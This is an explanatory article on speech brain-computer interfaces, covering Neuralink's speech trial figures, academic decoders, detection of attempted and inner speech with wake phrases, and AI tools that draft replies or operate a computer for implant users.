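He rated a sentence "mostly correct" when about two thirds or more of its words were right, and "correct" only when it came out exactly as he meant it, so a missing plural was enough to fail it. By that standard, 53.3% of his sentences were correct. They averaged 10.7 words, so if errors struck words at random, word accuracy would be about 94%, well below 99%. The actual figure was probably lower, because some of his utterances were very long and errors tend to cluster. Tiredness, speed and topic all affected the result, and he had not been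 given sentences to copy.

His corrections and ratings also kept the decoder up to date. The software retrained itself in the background, using each sentence he confirmed as a new labelled example, so he needed at most 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, and sometimes none. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array were still picking up spikes after 19 months. Unlike Neuralink's threads, these arrays are stiff and connect to a cart of computers by cables through his skin.

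Harrell could also move and click a cursor by attempting hand movements, even though his electrodes were in his speech area. His team wrote for Springer Nature Communities that this surprised researchers who had assumed cursor control needed electrodes elsewhere. He scored 2.9 bits per second on a grid task, well below the best scores from implants in the hand area but enough to run his computer. The result is relevant to Neuralink because it suggests that a person with a speech implant may not have to give up the cursor.

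### Neuralink's late turn to speech

Neuralink's speech trials came after all of the results from 2021 to 2024. It began recruiting for a speech trial in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and its American study, VOICE, followed in October at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. Both use the same hardware as the cursor trials, according to The Verge.

Matt Angle, chief executive of the rival company Paradromics, told The Verge that Neuralink was wrong to start with movement. Paradromics began in 2015, a year before Neuralink, and chose speech as its first goal. Angle argues that nothing improves a patient's life as much as being able to talk to the people they love, and that typing with a cursor is too slow for conversation.

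Sergey Stavisky, who helped lead the UC Davis work, disagrees. When Neuralink started in 2016, academic trials had already shown that cursor control worked, and better hardware could turn it into a useful device. Speech was much riskier, and Stavisky himself did not move to it until 2019.

Neither man is neutral. Angle competes with Neuralink, and Stavisky has been its paid consultant and is loosely connected to Paradromics's trial. Stavisky's argument is convincing for Neuralink's choice in 2016, but less so for the years after 2021, when a speech decoder had worked in a paralysed person and Neuralink had yet to put an implant in anyone. The Verge's article includes no reply from Neuralink to Angle's criticism.

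Patients do not all share Angle's priorities. Spero Koulouras, who has ALS and cannot speak or use his limbs, told The Verge that he would choose cursor control "by a mile" because he spends his days writing code and designing in 3D. He also described family gatherings as "torturous" because he cannot joke in real time. Ian Burkhart, who used a movement BCI for years after a spinal cord injury, can speak but would still like a speech BCI to enter text into a computer quickly. The Verge also said that decoded speech could be a faster way to instruct chatbots and agents, and Neuralink's Grok prototype uses it for this purpose.

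American insurers already pay for some devices that speak for people who cannot. Burkhart thinks this might make reimbursement simpler for speech than for cursor control, which has no such precedent.

### The VOICE study

VOICE mainly measures safety. Its primary endpoint is the number of adverse events related to the device or the surgery in the 12 months after implantation, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), and speech performance is a secondary endpoint. The study may therefore succeed by its main measure even if the decoder is mediocre.

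According to its registry entry, Neuralink's study accepts people aged 22 to 75 who can communicate in English, have a life expectancy of at least a year and have a stable caregiver. It excludes anyone who needs MRI scans. These rules favour fairly healthy people with good support at home. Neuralink contacted Koulouras about its speech trial in June 2025, but his breathing was so weak that he would have needed a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) to take part, and he declined.

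VOICE also accepts people who have had strokes, who may be harder to help. A brainstem stroke can leave the speech motor cortex intact, as it did in the 2021 UCSF participant, but a stroke in that part of the cortex may destroy the cells the decoder depends on. Paradromics plans to start with patients who have ALS or injuries to muscles or nerves, and to try other brain areas later for patients with cortical strokes.

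The study began on 3 October 2025. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its completion date as 31 October 2028 and the legal deadline for reporting results as one year later. Until that deadline, Neuralink can largely choose what to publish and when.

Neuralink has mostly used videos to present its speech work. Shock received his implant in January 2026 as the second VOICE participant, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*. On 24 March, Neuralink posted a video of a participant who could still speak but was hard to understand. The technology website Noqta identifies him as Shock. Neuralink introduced Shock by name in another video on 23 April.

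The September demonstration featured a different man, Terry, whose ALS had first affected his speech and swallowing. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) calls him the third VOICE participant. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (Darth Sahara, 2026) calls him the second, which does not fit with Shock's place in the study. Terry's first decoded output was "hello world", and by the end of the video he was using a synthetic version of his old voice to tell his wife that he loved her. The video drew more than six million views within days. זרחין, writing about what appears to be the same video, argued that the real test of such a system is years of use.

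Two details of Terry's case remain unclear. Quintet reports 3,000 recording channels in his speech area, about three times as many as a single N1 has. Quintet doesn't explain the difference, though several implants or a newer model would account for it. Quintet also says the channels responded when Terry attempted to speak, whereas Myle describes imagined speech in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

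### The figures of 28 October 2026

Neuralink published its first performance figures for speech on 28 October, the day before it showed the Grok prototype. One participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented data from it at the annual meeting of NEALS, an ALS research network.

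The company did not name the participant, who could be Shock, Terry or someone else, so the figures may not describe the decoder behind the Grok prototype. It is also unclear when the week began. In 凤凰网's headline, it starts with the implantation, but in the article it starts when the participant began using the system. Those two events may be weeks apart if the participant needed time to recover from surgery.

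Neuralink has not said whether the participant copied sentences or chose the words, and the gap between Harrell's copying tests and his daily life shows how much that difference can matter. According to Huxiu's commentary, 75 could be a peak or an average. Neuralink has also not given separate results for text and synthetic speech, or shown how the decoder performed after the first week, and there is no full paper.

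With those gaps in mind, the figures compare with the academic results as follows.

| System | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | Man, brainstem stroke | 128, on the surface | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2023 | Woman, ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| UC Davis, 2024 | Harrell, ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
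| UC Davis, 2026, silent copying | Harrell, ALS | 256, in the cortex | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | One person with ALS, unnamed | Not stated | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

Neuralink's participant was faster than anyone else in the table and made about a quarter as many errors as the Stanford participant with a vocabulary of the same size. Harrell's decoder made fewer errors but was slower. Its error rate was nearly 10% after about two hours of training data, so 5.8% within a week would be a strong start for Neuralink.

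One person's result cannot show how much of the speaking rate is due to the implant. The rate depends partly on the speaker. Harrell, for example, sped up by more than half after he stopped using his voice. A participant whose mouth still moves fairly well might attempt words faster than one in a later stage of ALS, and more electrodes might also increase the rate.

Paradromics, a close competitor of Neuralink, announced on 14 September that its first participant had gone beyond copying sentences chosen by researchers. The participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked with her grandchildren on the phone.

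Error rate matters more than speed for computer commands, because commands are short. If errors fell randomly on 5.8% of words, about one in four five-word commands would contain an error. Common requests would probably have fewer errors, because the language model favours familiar wording, and requests with unusual names would have more.

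## Detecting the intent to speak and phrases said in the mind

An implant records brain activity all day, even while its user listens to a friend, reads or thinks about dinner. If a speech decoder processes all of that activity, it will turn some of it into words. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues warn in *Don't put words in my mouth* (2025) that unintended output can disrupt a conversation, and that caregivers may start to disregard a BCI that produces too much of it. When the output goes to an agent, the agent may also act on it.

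In the laboratory, researchers mostly didn't need to detect when a participant intended to speak, because participants spoke on cue and the software decoded the next few seconds. Dash, Ferrari and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *NeuroVAD* that most speech decoders still assumed the start and end of each utterance were known. Someone using a BCI at home speaks without a cue, so the system has to detect when each utterance starts and ends.

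### Switches and eye tracking

The simplest way to signal an intent to speak is with a switch. According to Antipov, Neuralink's speech participant used to have to start and stop the decoding program separately each time he wanted to talk. Someone who cannot press a key needs a carer to do this, or a second way of controlling the computer.

Casey Harrell operated some of his system's switches with his eyes. Its speech decoder ran continuously, but he turned cursor control on and off by looking at an on-screen button for between half a second and a second. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eye tracker took less than 30 seconds to calibrate each morning. It could need recalibrating if he or the monitor moved, or if the light changed. If tracking became too poor for him to reach the calibration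 button, a carer had to open the calibration with a mouse.

Gaze worked well only for large buttons. On a grid of 36 squares, Harrell scored 2.59 bits per second with his eyes and 1.67 with the neural cursor. On a finer grid of 196 squares, his gaze score fell to 0.80, while his cursor score rose to 2.90. Gaze is also socially awkward, because a person who must look at a button before speaking has to look away from whoever they are talking to. Using a neural cursor instead leaves the eyes a little freer but adds a movement and a click to every remark.

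### How neural voice activity detection works

The alternative is to detect from brain activity alone when a person starts and stops trying to speak. *Iterative alignment discovery of speech-associated neural activity* calls this neural voice activity detection and says it is crucial for people who make no sound a microphone could pick up. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* argues for running this detector before the speech decoder, so the decoder works only when the person means to talk. This saves computation and keeps some private activity away from the decoder.

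*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex for neuroprosthetic decoding* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech detector tested with the man from UCSF's 2021 study and the woman who spoke through an avatar in 2023. Both have electrodes on the surface of the brain. Two hundred times a second, a neural network estimates the probability that the person is silent, preparing to speak, speaking, listening or reading. (The man's version left out reading.) The software averages the most recent speech probabilities to smooth out brief jumps. It marks the start of speech when the average has stayed above a threshold for half a second, and the end when it has stayed below the threshold for the same time.

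Both the threshold and the waiting time affect the errors. Suppose a simpler detector gives one probability of speech every tenth of a second:

0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2

The person laughs briefly in the second window and tries to say a short word from the fifth to the ninth. Four possible rules give the following results with these invented numbers.

| Rule for declaring a start | Result |
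|---|---|
| Above 0.5 for one window | False start on the laugh |
| Above 0.5 for three windows in a row | Ignores the laugh, detects the word in window 7 |
| Above 0.5 for six windows in a row | Misses the word |
| Above 0.85 for three windows in a row | Misses the word |

A stricter rule prevents false starts but misses more real attempts to speak. A longer wait also adds delay, and no single setting suits everyone. Harrell's mouse clicks used a similar rule, and he could adjust the balance by changing how many of the 10-millisecond estimates within a 70-millisecond window had to indicate a click before it registered.

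The software can detect speech late without losing the first sounds if it stores recent brain activity and goes back to it. Silva and colleagues' system starts decoding from half a second or a second before the detected start. The end of an utterance is harder to handle this way. If the silence required to mark the end is too short, a pause for thought splits a sentence in two, and if it is too long, the user waits after every remark.

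Training a detector requires examples in which someone has marked when speech began and ended, usually using a microphone. In *Real-time detection of spoken speech from unlabeled ECoG signals*, Angrick, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to train one without these marks. Their participant, a 62-year-old man with ALS, could still speak a little, so they could check the results against recordings of his voice. He read single words from a screen and spoke for about 1.2 seconds in each five-second trial. An algorithm sorted his brain activity into two recurring patterns, and they used how long each pattern lasted to work out which one was speech.

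A neural network trained on these labels recognised 79% of the 10-millisecond windows that contained speech and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The same kind of network trained with microphone labels recognised 89% and wrongly flagged 4%. With 100 windows in a second, even the better network would wrongly flag about four windows in every second of silence. A usable system has to combine many windows before it registers the start of speech.

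### False starts while listening and reading

Hearing speech activates some of the same cortex as producing it. Schippers and colleagues recorded brain activity from five people during treatment for epilepsy as they spoke and listened to the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti". About 11% of the electrodes that were active when they spoke aloud were also active when they listened. A decoder trained only on their own speech sometimes classified syllables they heard as syllables they had spoken. A classifier whose training data included listening could distinguish hearing, speaking and rest with high accuracy.

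Silva and colleagues used such examples in their detector and added a second check. When the detector signals that speech has started, another network examines a four-second window around that moment and estimates whether the person was attempting speech, listening or reading. The system continues only if the estimated probability of attempted speech is above 65%. The longer window makes the decision more reliable, and the check adds only about a tenth of a second because the word decoder already has to wait for several seconds of data. However, a wait of three seconds or more after each start would be noticeable in a conversation.

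The two participants listened to podcasts and read articles, both between attempts to speak and for several minutes at a time without speaking. The system made no false starts during 63.2 minutes of reading and listening, or during six minutes in which the man silently recalled memories, such as his happiest from childhood. One of his laughs did trigger it. The system detected 95.6% of the man's speech attempts and 98.0% of the woman's. When the researchers reran the long listening and reading recordings without either safeguard, the woman's detector made a false start as often as every 27 seconds and the man's every three minutes.

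The improvement is large, but an hour is a short test. Even if the true rate were nearly three false starts an hour, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 63 minutes.

### Keywords and spoken commands

Detecting speech shows that a person is trying to talk, but not whether the words are for a computer or for someone in the room. Voice assistants such as Siri separate the two with a wake phrase. In *Keyword Spotting Using Human Electrocorticographic Recordings*, Milsap, Collard and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with brain activity. Their eight participants could all speak and had electrodes on the surface of the brain to help doctors find the source of their epileptic seizures.

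The participants said 12 syllables, such as "bah", "dah" and "pee", and the researchers treated each syllable in turn as the keyword. The software first compared incoming brain activity with an average pattern for speaking to detect when the person spoke. For this step, the researchers left out electrodes over a hearing area because other people's voices could have triggered them. The software then compared the activity with patterns for particular sounds and classified the utterance as the keyword or something else. The whole process took about a second.

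The best detector found its keyword all five times in a test of 60 utterances, with two false alarms. Most of the others did worse. That participant's electrode signals hardly differed between the vowels in "bah" and "bee", so false alarms tended to come from syllables with the keyword's consonant and the other vowel. The test was unusually hard because all the syllables were short and similar, whereas companies choose wake phrases that are long and rare in conversation. It was also easier in one way, because participants spoke aloud, one syllable at a time, with silence in between.

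In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual with ALS* (2023), Luo, Angrick and colleagues moved from syllables to working commands. The man who later took part in Angrick's study said "up", "down", "left", "right", "enter" or "back" whenever he chose. Software detected each peak in average activity across 60 electrodes and classified the surrounding 2.5 seconds as one of the six words. He could use the commands to move around a grid of options, turn a lamp on and off and choose a video.

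The decoder identified a median of 90.59% of his commands correctly over three months without retraining. Each result arrived about 1.2 seconds after he finished the word. The system falsely detected a command about once every five minutes and missed one about as often. When he controlled real devices, accuracy was 86.49% and false detections rose to 0.71 a minute.

To turn the system on for these tasks, he had to say "enter" three times in a row, a simple wake phrase that kept a single false "enter" from starting it. In a separate test, he mouthed the commands silently and the system decoded 85.18% of them correctly, but the screen told him when to begin. In *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026) later followed a participant with the same type of implant for 25 months and found that decoding stayed stable as the disease slowly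 progressed.

### Inner speech in the motor cortex

All of these systems relied on attempted speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examined whether words said only in the mind also appear in the activity that a speech implant records. The Stanford-led team worked with four people who had stiff electrode arrays in the motor cortex. T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, was the participant in Stanford's 2023 speech study. T15 was Harrell. T16 was a 52-year-old woman who had survived a brainstem stroke, and T17 was a 33-year-old man with ALS who depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

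The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying or hearing them, listened to them and read them silently. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Using signals from participant T12's electrodes, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined making with her mouth. For participant T16, it was more accurate when the words were heard (92.1%) than when T16 tried to say them (80.0%).

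Inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech. The words kept roughly the same relationships to one another, but the differences between them were smaller, about half as large in one of T12's recording areas. The strength of the signal may also depend on how a person imagines a word. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) found more activity in brain scans of eight people when they repeated syllables loudly in their minds than when they repeated them softly. Imagining a wake phrase louder might therefore make it easier to detect.

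Kunz and colleagues then decoded whole sentences as the participants imagined saying them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 24% for T12, 14% for Harrell and 33% for T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it ranged from 26% to 54% across Harrell's and T16's sessions. Decoding Harrell's attempted speech produced far fewer errors.

The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. In *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication*, Willett quotes Harrell describing attempted speech as "like you're stuck in quicksand". Inner speech may also be faster. Willett's example reached 146 words a minute, close to ordinary conversation, but 29% of the words were wrong even with a 50-word vocabulary.

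A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance in all three people tested. A user may therefore produce output unintentionally by thinking in words, even if nobody designed the system to decode inner speech.

### Decoding thoughts that nobody asked for

In those tests the researchers told people what to say in their minds. To see whether they could also detect spontaneous inner speech, they gave T12 a task that people often solve with words. She memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. From the activity in her speech area while she waited, the researchers could identify the direction of each arrow better than chance, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself.

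She might instead have been planning the hand movements, so the researchers tried two other tasks. One used a single arrow, which needs little rehearsal, and the other used a line drawing, which is easier to remember as a picture. They could not decode the directions from the same area in either task. Decoding improved when they asked her to remember arrows in words rather than as an image. T16 showed a similar but weaker effect.

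Harrell and T16 also counted shapes of one colour in a crowded grid, without being told to count in words. The researchers fed their brain activity to a decoder that could output only the numbers one to twenty and did not favour any order. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the counting went on, but not in a comparison using imagined sentences.

Less structured thought was much harder to decode. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words when the researchers asked Harrell to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, and 5.8 when they asked him to clear his mind. T16's averages were 9.3 and 4.6. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers did not publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy. They could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. But a decoder that produces several words while someone is trying to think of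 nothing still needs a gate to keep those words, even wrong ones, from reaching an agent.

### Separating attempted from inner speech

Although the word patterns were similar, the average level of activity differed between attempted and inner speech. The researchers mixed both kinds of trial together, so that gradual changes in the recording could not explain the difference. They then calculated the direction that separated the two averages:

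v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / |c_attempted − c_inner|

Each c is the average activity across all seven words, a list of 128 numbers with two for each electrode on a 64-electrode array. Dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction. The score for a new recording x is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the matching value in v. A higher score means the recording looks more like attempted speech. When the researchers removed this direction from the data, a classifier still identified the words about as well, but it confused attempted speech with inner speech more often.

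The difference also appeared in T17, who could not move his mouth at all. This result is encouraging for people who have lost all speech movement, though it comes from one person.

The first safeguard that Kunz and colleagues tested uses this difference. They trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. They tested it on recorded data but not in real time. It decoded attempted speech about as accurately as before and produced far less output from inner speech. This safeguard suits a BCI for attempted speech, but it would make a BCI that relies on inner speech useless.

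In a test of a wake phrase for inner-speech BCIs, participant T12 had to say "chittychittybangbang" in her mind before a sentence to unlock the decoder's output. The phrase was deliberately complicated so that she would rarely think it by accident. In 80 real-time trials, she imagined each of 40 sentences once with the phrase and once without it. The system correctly produced or withheld output in 79 trials (98.75%).

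That is impressive given that the decoder, once unlocked, got 43.45% of words wrong even with a 50-word vocabulary. The length of the phrase probably helped, and so did the language model, in which the researchers had set the phrase's probability to 50% of utterances, exactly its frequency in the test. In daily life a person would use the phrase far less often, so a model with that setting would probably detect it too readily. The test also used prompted sentences, not hours of ordinary thinking.

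### Two ways to recognise a wake phrase

Kunz and colleagues' system decoded all of T12's imagined speech into phonemes and then text, and blocked the output until it detected their phrase. This design reuses an existing decoder, and changing the phrase may require little more than adding it to the vocabulary and adjusting the language model.

The phrase has to be in the vocabulary. A standard pronouncing dictionary is unlikely to contain "Neuralink", so unless it were added, the software would replace it with more familiar words. Recognition also depends on the decoder's accuracy. At a word error rate of 5.8%, a two-word phrase would come out wrong about 11% of the time if errors were random. At 26%, the lowest rate for inner speech with the large vocabulary, it would come out wrong about 45% of the time. Accepting near matches would reduce these failures but cause more false activations.

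The other design trains a separate detector for the phrase, as Milsap and colleagues did for their syllables. It learns from examples of the phrase and of everything else, and outputs only yes or no. Phones and smart speakers similarly use a small program on the device that turns on full speech recognition when it detects the wake phrase. Such a detector needs less computing power, and engineers can set its threshold without affecting the speech decoder. It also avoids turning all of a person's inner speech into text, which matters for privacy.

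Its drawback is that the user has to train it by repeating the phrase many times, and may have to do so again if the phrase changes or the recordings drift. The examples of "everything else" are even harder to collect, because they should cover conversation, reading, laughter, counting and whatever else the person does in a day. Leaving out reading or listening could cause the kind of false starts that Silva and colleagues saw.

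Engineers can combine the designs. A speech detector could run all the time, a phrase detector could check each detected utterance, and the full decoder could then confirm the phrase in text. Each extra check removes some false activations but also adds some misses.

### How many false activations in a day?

Small error rates add up when a detector runs continuously. For example, a wake-phrase detector that made one decision every second for 16 waking hours would make 57,600 decisions a day. If p is the chance that it wrongly finds the phrase in any one second, the expected number of false activations per day is 57,600 × p.

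| Assumed error rate per second | False activations per day |
|---|---|
| 1% | 576 |
| 0.1% | 58 |
| 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.001% | 0.6 |

A detector that was right 99.9% of the time would still activate by mistake about once every 17 minutes. In practice errors would cluster, for example during a long phone call, so some days could have many more than others.

Luo and colleagues measured 0.19 false detections a minute for any command, which is easier to trigger than a wake phrase. That rate would produce about 180 false detections in a 16-hour day. Requiring three "enter" commands in a row would cut this to about one false activation a day if each false detection were equally likely to be any of the six words, because only one in 216 runs of three would be all "enter". A time limit between the words would cut it further.

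A system with a wake phrase must also stay locked during ordinary sentences. In T12's test, the system unlocked by mistake on at most one of the 40 sentences without the phrase. Harrell communicated about 410 sentences on each day he used his BCI. If the true error rate were one in 40, someone who communicated as much as he did would unlock the system by accident about ten times a day. The true rate could be much lower, but 40 sentences are too few to show it. To be 95% confident that a detector activates by mistake less than once a day on average, researchers would need to run it for about three full days of normal life without a false activation.

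## From AI that drafts replies to AI that operates the computer

Before October 2026, implant users with access to a language model mostly used it for writing. The model suggested words, and the user chose among them and sent the result. Carrying out a whole task from a one-sentence request requires a different kind of software and leaves many more decisions to it.

### Synchron's suggested replies

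Synchron, an American company, makes an implant that needs no hole in the skull. Doctors thread a metal mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it lies in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The electrodes record through the vessel wall and pick up the blurred activity of many neurons at once, so the user gets only a few commands, mainly a click. Spelling a ten-word reply takes around 50 selections, each of them slow because the user has so few commands.

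In July 2024 Synchron connected its software to OpenAI's models to reduce that work. The new chat feature suggests messages based on the context, including the user's emotions (Silverwood, 2024, *Synchron integrates generative AI speech to brain interface software*). It also draws on past conversations, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT brain implant lets users control devices*, and the user can send a suggestion with a single click.

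Mark, a 64-year-old user who had spent a year learning to control his devices with the implant, told CNBC in a story carried by NBC San Diego that the feature saved him time and energy when texting. He also thought the suggestions were getting closer to things he would say, including the occasional swear word. This is one man's impression, and it doesn't show how often none of the suggestions suited him.

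The saving reduces how much the user contributes to the message. Choosing one of four suggestions conveys at most two bits (log₂ 4), and the rest of the message comes from the model. A user who wants to say something the model has not suggested must go back to spelling or settle for a suggestion that is close enough.

In May 2025 Synchron announced that its system would work with the BCI Human Interface Device protocol, a new Apple standard for connecting BCIs to its devices. Computers recognise keyboards and mice through similar standards. Earlier BCIs had to connect as another type of device. A tablet treated the BrainGate system, for example, as a Bluetooth mouse. With Apple's protocol, an iPhone, iPad or Vision Pro headset recognises the implant as its own type of input device. The Apple device can also send the BCI information about what is on the screen. This helps the decoder because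 a weak signal is easier to interpret when there are only a few items the user could be selecting. In August 2025 Synchron showed a participant with ALS using the protocol to open apps and write text on an iPad.

### Brad Smith and Grok

Grok first helped a Neuralink participant with writing. In April 2025 Brad Smith, the company's third participant, posted on X that he was typing with his brain and invited questions, promising to answer at least every verified user. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that he used Grok to draft his responses.

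At about 12 words a minute, the speed at which The Verge later timed him, he would have needed nearly seven hours of continuous typing to write a hundred 50-word answers. Instead, he could give the gist of each answer and have Grok write the sentences.

MIT Technology Review, which Futurism cites, raised the concern that this blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests. Smith told the magazine that he was responsible for the content and had used AI to draft it. He also described an app in development that would listen to a conversation and offer him replies in a synthetic copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, one of the suggestions was a bouquet of carrots, which Smith was delighted with and picked. He said the app was imperfect but kept him in the conversation.

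His defence works better for the posts than for the carrot joke. Someone answering questions on X can read a draft and change it or throw it away, as a politician does with a speechwriter's text. In live conversation, the user has only a few seconds to choose before the subject moves on, and the friend hears the joke in Smith's voice with no sign that a model came up with it. Smith knew about both problems and preferred them to silence, which is a strong argument for letting him decide. But the friend may still want to know how much of the conversation is with Smith.

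Authorship is less of a problem when the output is an action, because it hardly matters who worded a command like "open YouTube". But when a user tells an agent to answer an email, the agent has to write the reply as well as send it, so authorship becomes a problem again.

### Shared control

In a separate line of research, AI helps with the steering. The user keeps moving a cursor or a robot arm, while software guesses the goal and adds a push towards it. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave this a general form in 2013, in a paper on "policy blending" that *NI-ACT* (2026), a recent paper on brain-controlled robots, cites among earlier work. In its simplest version:

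u = (1 − α) u_person + α u_AI

Here u is the machine's movement, u_person is the movement decoded from the user, and u_AI is the movement toward the goal the software predicts. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the software does. Suppose the decoder estimates that the user wants to move right at 100 pixels a second and up at 40, while the software predicts that the target is directly to the right, so u_AI is 100 right and 0 up. With α at 0.5, the cursor moves right at 100 and up at 20, which removes half the apparent error.

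Designers usually let α grow with the software's confidence in its guess. That confidence can come from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability, before the user moves, that they want that goal, and P(path | goal) is the probability of their path so far if they do. A user might open mail nine times as often as the calendar next to it. If they want the calendar today, and their path so far is four times as likely for someone heading there, the odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of mail. The software therefore gives the calendar only a 31% chance and pulls the cursor the wrong way. The user can overcome the pull by continuing to steer towards the calendar, provided α stays low enough. A language model that changes "Bale" to "mail" makes the same kind of mistake, but the user can't correct it by steering.

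John Downey and colleagues tested the idea with brain implants in 2016. Two people paralyzed in all four limbs used a robot arm to move objects. A camera system located the objects and determined how to grip them, but it began to help only when the arm's movements suggested that the person wanted to pick something up. With this help, both participants succeeded more often and found the task easier. One of them also tried choosing between two objects placed close together, and lifted one in 92% of attempts.

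The best-known recent result comes from Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who published *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* in 2025. Instead of an implant, their system uses electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), which pick up a much weaker and more blurred signal than a recording from inside the cortex. A neural network extracted features from this signal, and a Kalman filter like those used for implant-controlled cursors turned the features into movement.

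Four people took part, three without a disability and one man paralysed from the waist down. In the first task, they moved a cursor to eight targets around a screen and held it on each for half a second. In the second, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to new places on a table. A camera tracked the blocks' positions for the software. A different AI copilot helped with each task.

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He finished the block task in about six and a half minutes, but could not finish it without the copilot.

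An N1 user would probably gain less, because the software helps most when the signal is poor, and someone who already scores 10 bits per second has much less room to improve than someone steering by EEG. The tasks also suited the software, since with only eight possible targets, a rough indication of direction is nearly enough to identify the right one. A web page may have a hundred links, and the user may want to do something other than click one. The main result for people with paralysis comes from one man. Still, the study shows convincingly that better guessing about goals can make up for a good deal of missing brain signal, and Neuralink's "teleporting" cursor of October 2026 relies on the same principle.

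Researchers at Stanford had already moved closer to delegation. In their 2023 system, NOIR, three people without disabilities chose an object by looking at it on a screen. Each object flickered at a different rate, so the system could use EEG to identify the one they were looking at. They then imagined moving a hand or the legs to choose what the robot should do with the object, and could clench their jaw to confirm or reject a choice. The robot carried out the action by itself from a library of skills. The group completed 20 household tasks. Users no longer steered the robot, but they could request only the objects and skills that the engineers had built in.

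### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent removes that restriction, because the user can ask for anything they can put into words. The following table shows the agent's working loop for an invented request, "play a video about otters".

| Turn | What the model receives | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task and a picture of the desktop | Click the browser icon |
| 2 | A browser with an empty address bar | Type YouTube's address and press Enter |
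| 3 | YouTube's home page | Type "otters" in the search box and press Enter |
| 4 | A page of results | Click the first video |
| 5 | A cookie notice covering the video | Click "Reject all" |
| 6 | A playing video | Stop and report that the task is done |

The model itself only reads and writes. On each turn it receives the task, a screenshot and a record of its actions so far, and it writes a short description of one action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left edge and 88 from the top. An ordinary program then performs the click by sending the operating system the same signal a mouse would, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. Nobody wrote a rule for the cookie notice in turn 5. The model deals with it because it checks a new screenshot after every action, much as a person steering a cursor watches the screen, although here the model makes the corrections.

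The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of an action, when it reaches a limit on time or steps, or when the user stops it. The model has to judge when to write the final message, and it can be wrong. For example, it might mistake an advertisement for the requested video and report success.

An agent can also use many programs without screenshots, by sending them requests directly. It can create a calendar entry, for example, with one structured message instead of a dozen clicks. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends a direct connection for getting data and for repeated operations, and operating the screen when the agent has to see the program or work it visually. Direct requests avoid misread buttons and badly aimed clicks, but they work only where a developer has built support for them, while clicking works, at least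 in principle, on anything a person can use.

An agent on someone's own computer also needs permission to see and control it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, a Mac's owner must first allow the software to record the screen. Then, the first time Claude needs a particular app in a session, a prompt lists the apps Claude would control, any extra access it requests, such as to the clipboard, and how many other apps will be hidden while it works. The user's approval lasts only for that session.

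### How often agents succeed

OSWorld, published in 2024, is the usual test of these agents. It has 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, an office suite and an image editor. A script checks the final state of the computer, so an agent asked to change a spreadsheet passes only if the saved file is right. People who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them, while the best model at the time completed 12.2%.

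By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, which is slightly above the human score. This result is for a different model from Grok, and it understates what the best agents could do by the time of Neuralink's demonstration, because much stronger models had come out by then.

Passing the human average offers limited reassurance, because the people were working in unfamiliar programs with sometimes ambiguous instructions. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that about 15% of the tasks could be done using only a command line, and that roughly a tenth contained serious errors. The score also treats all failures alike, so an agent that gives up and one that deletes the wrong folder both get zero, even though the deletion does the user more harm.

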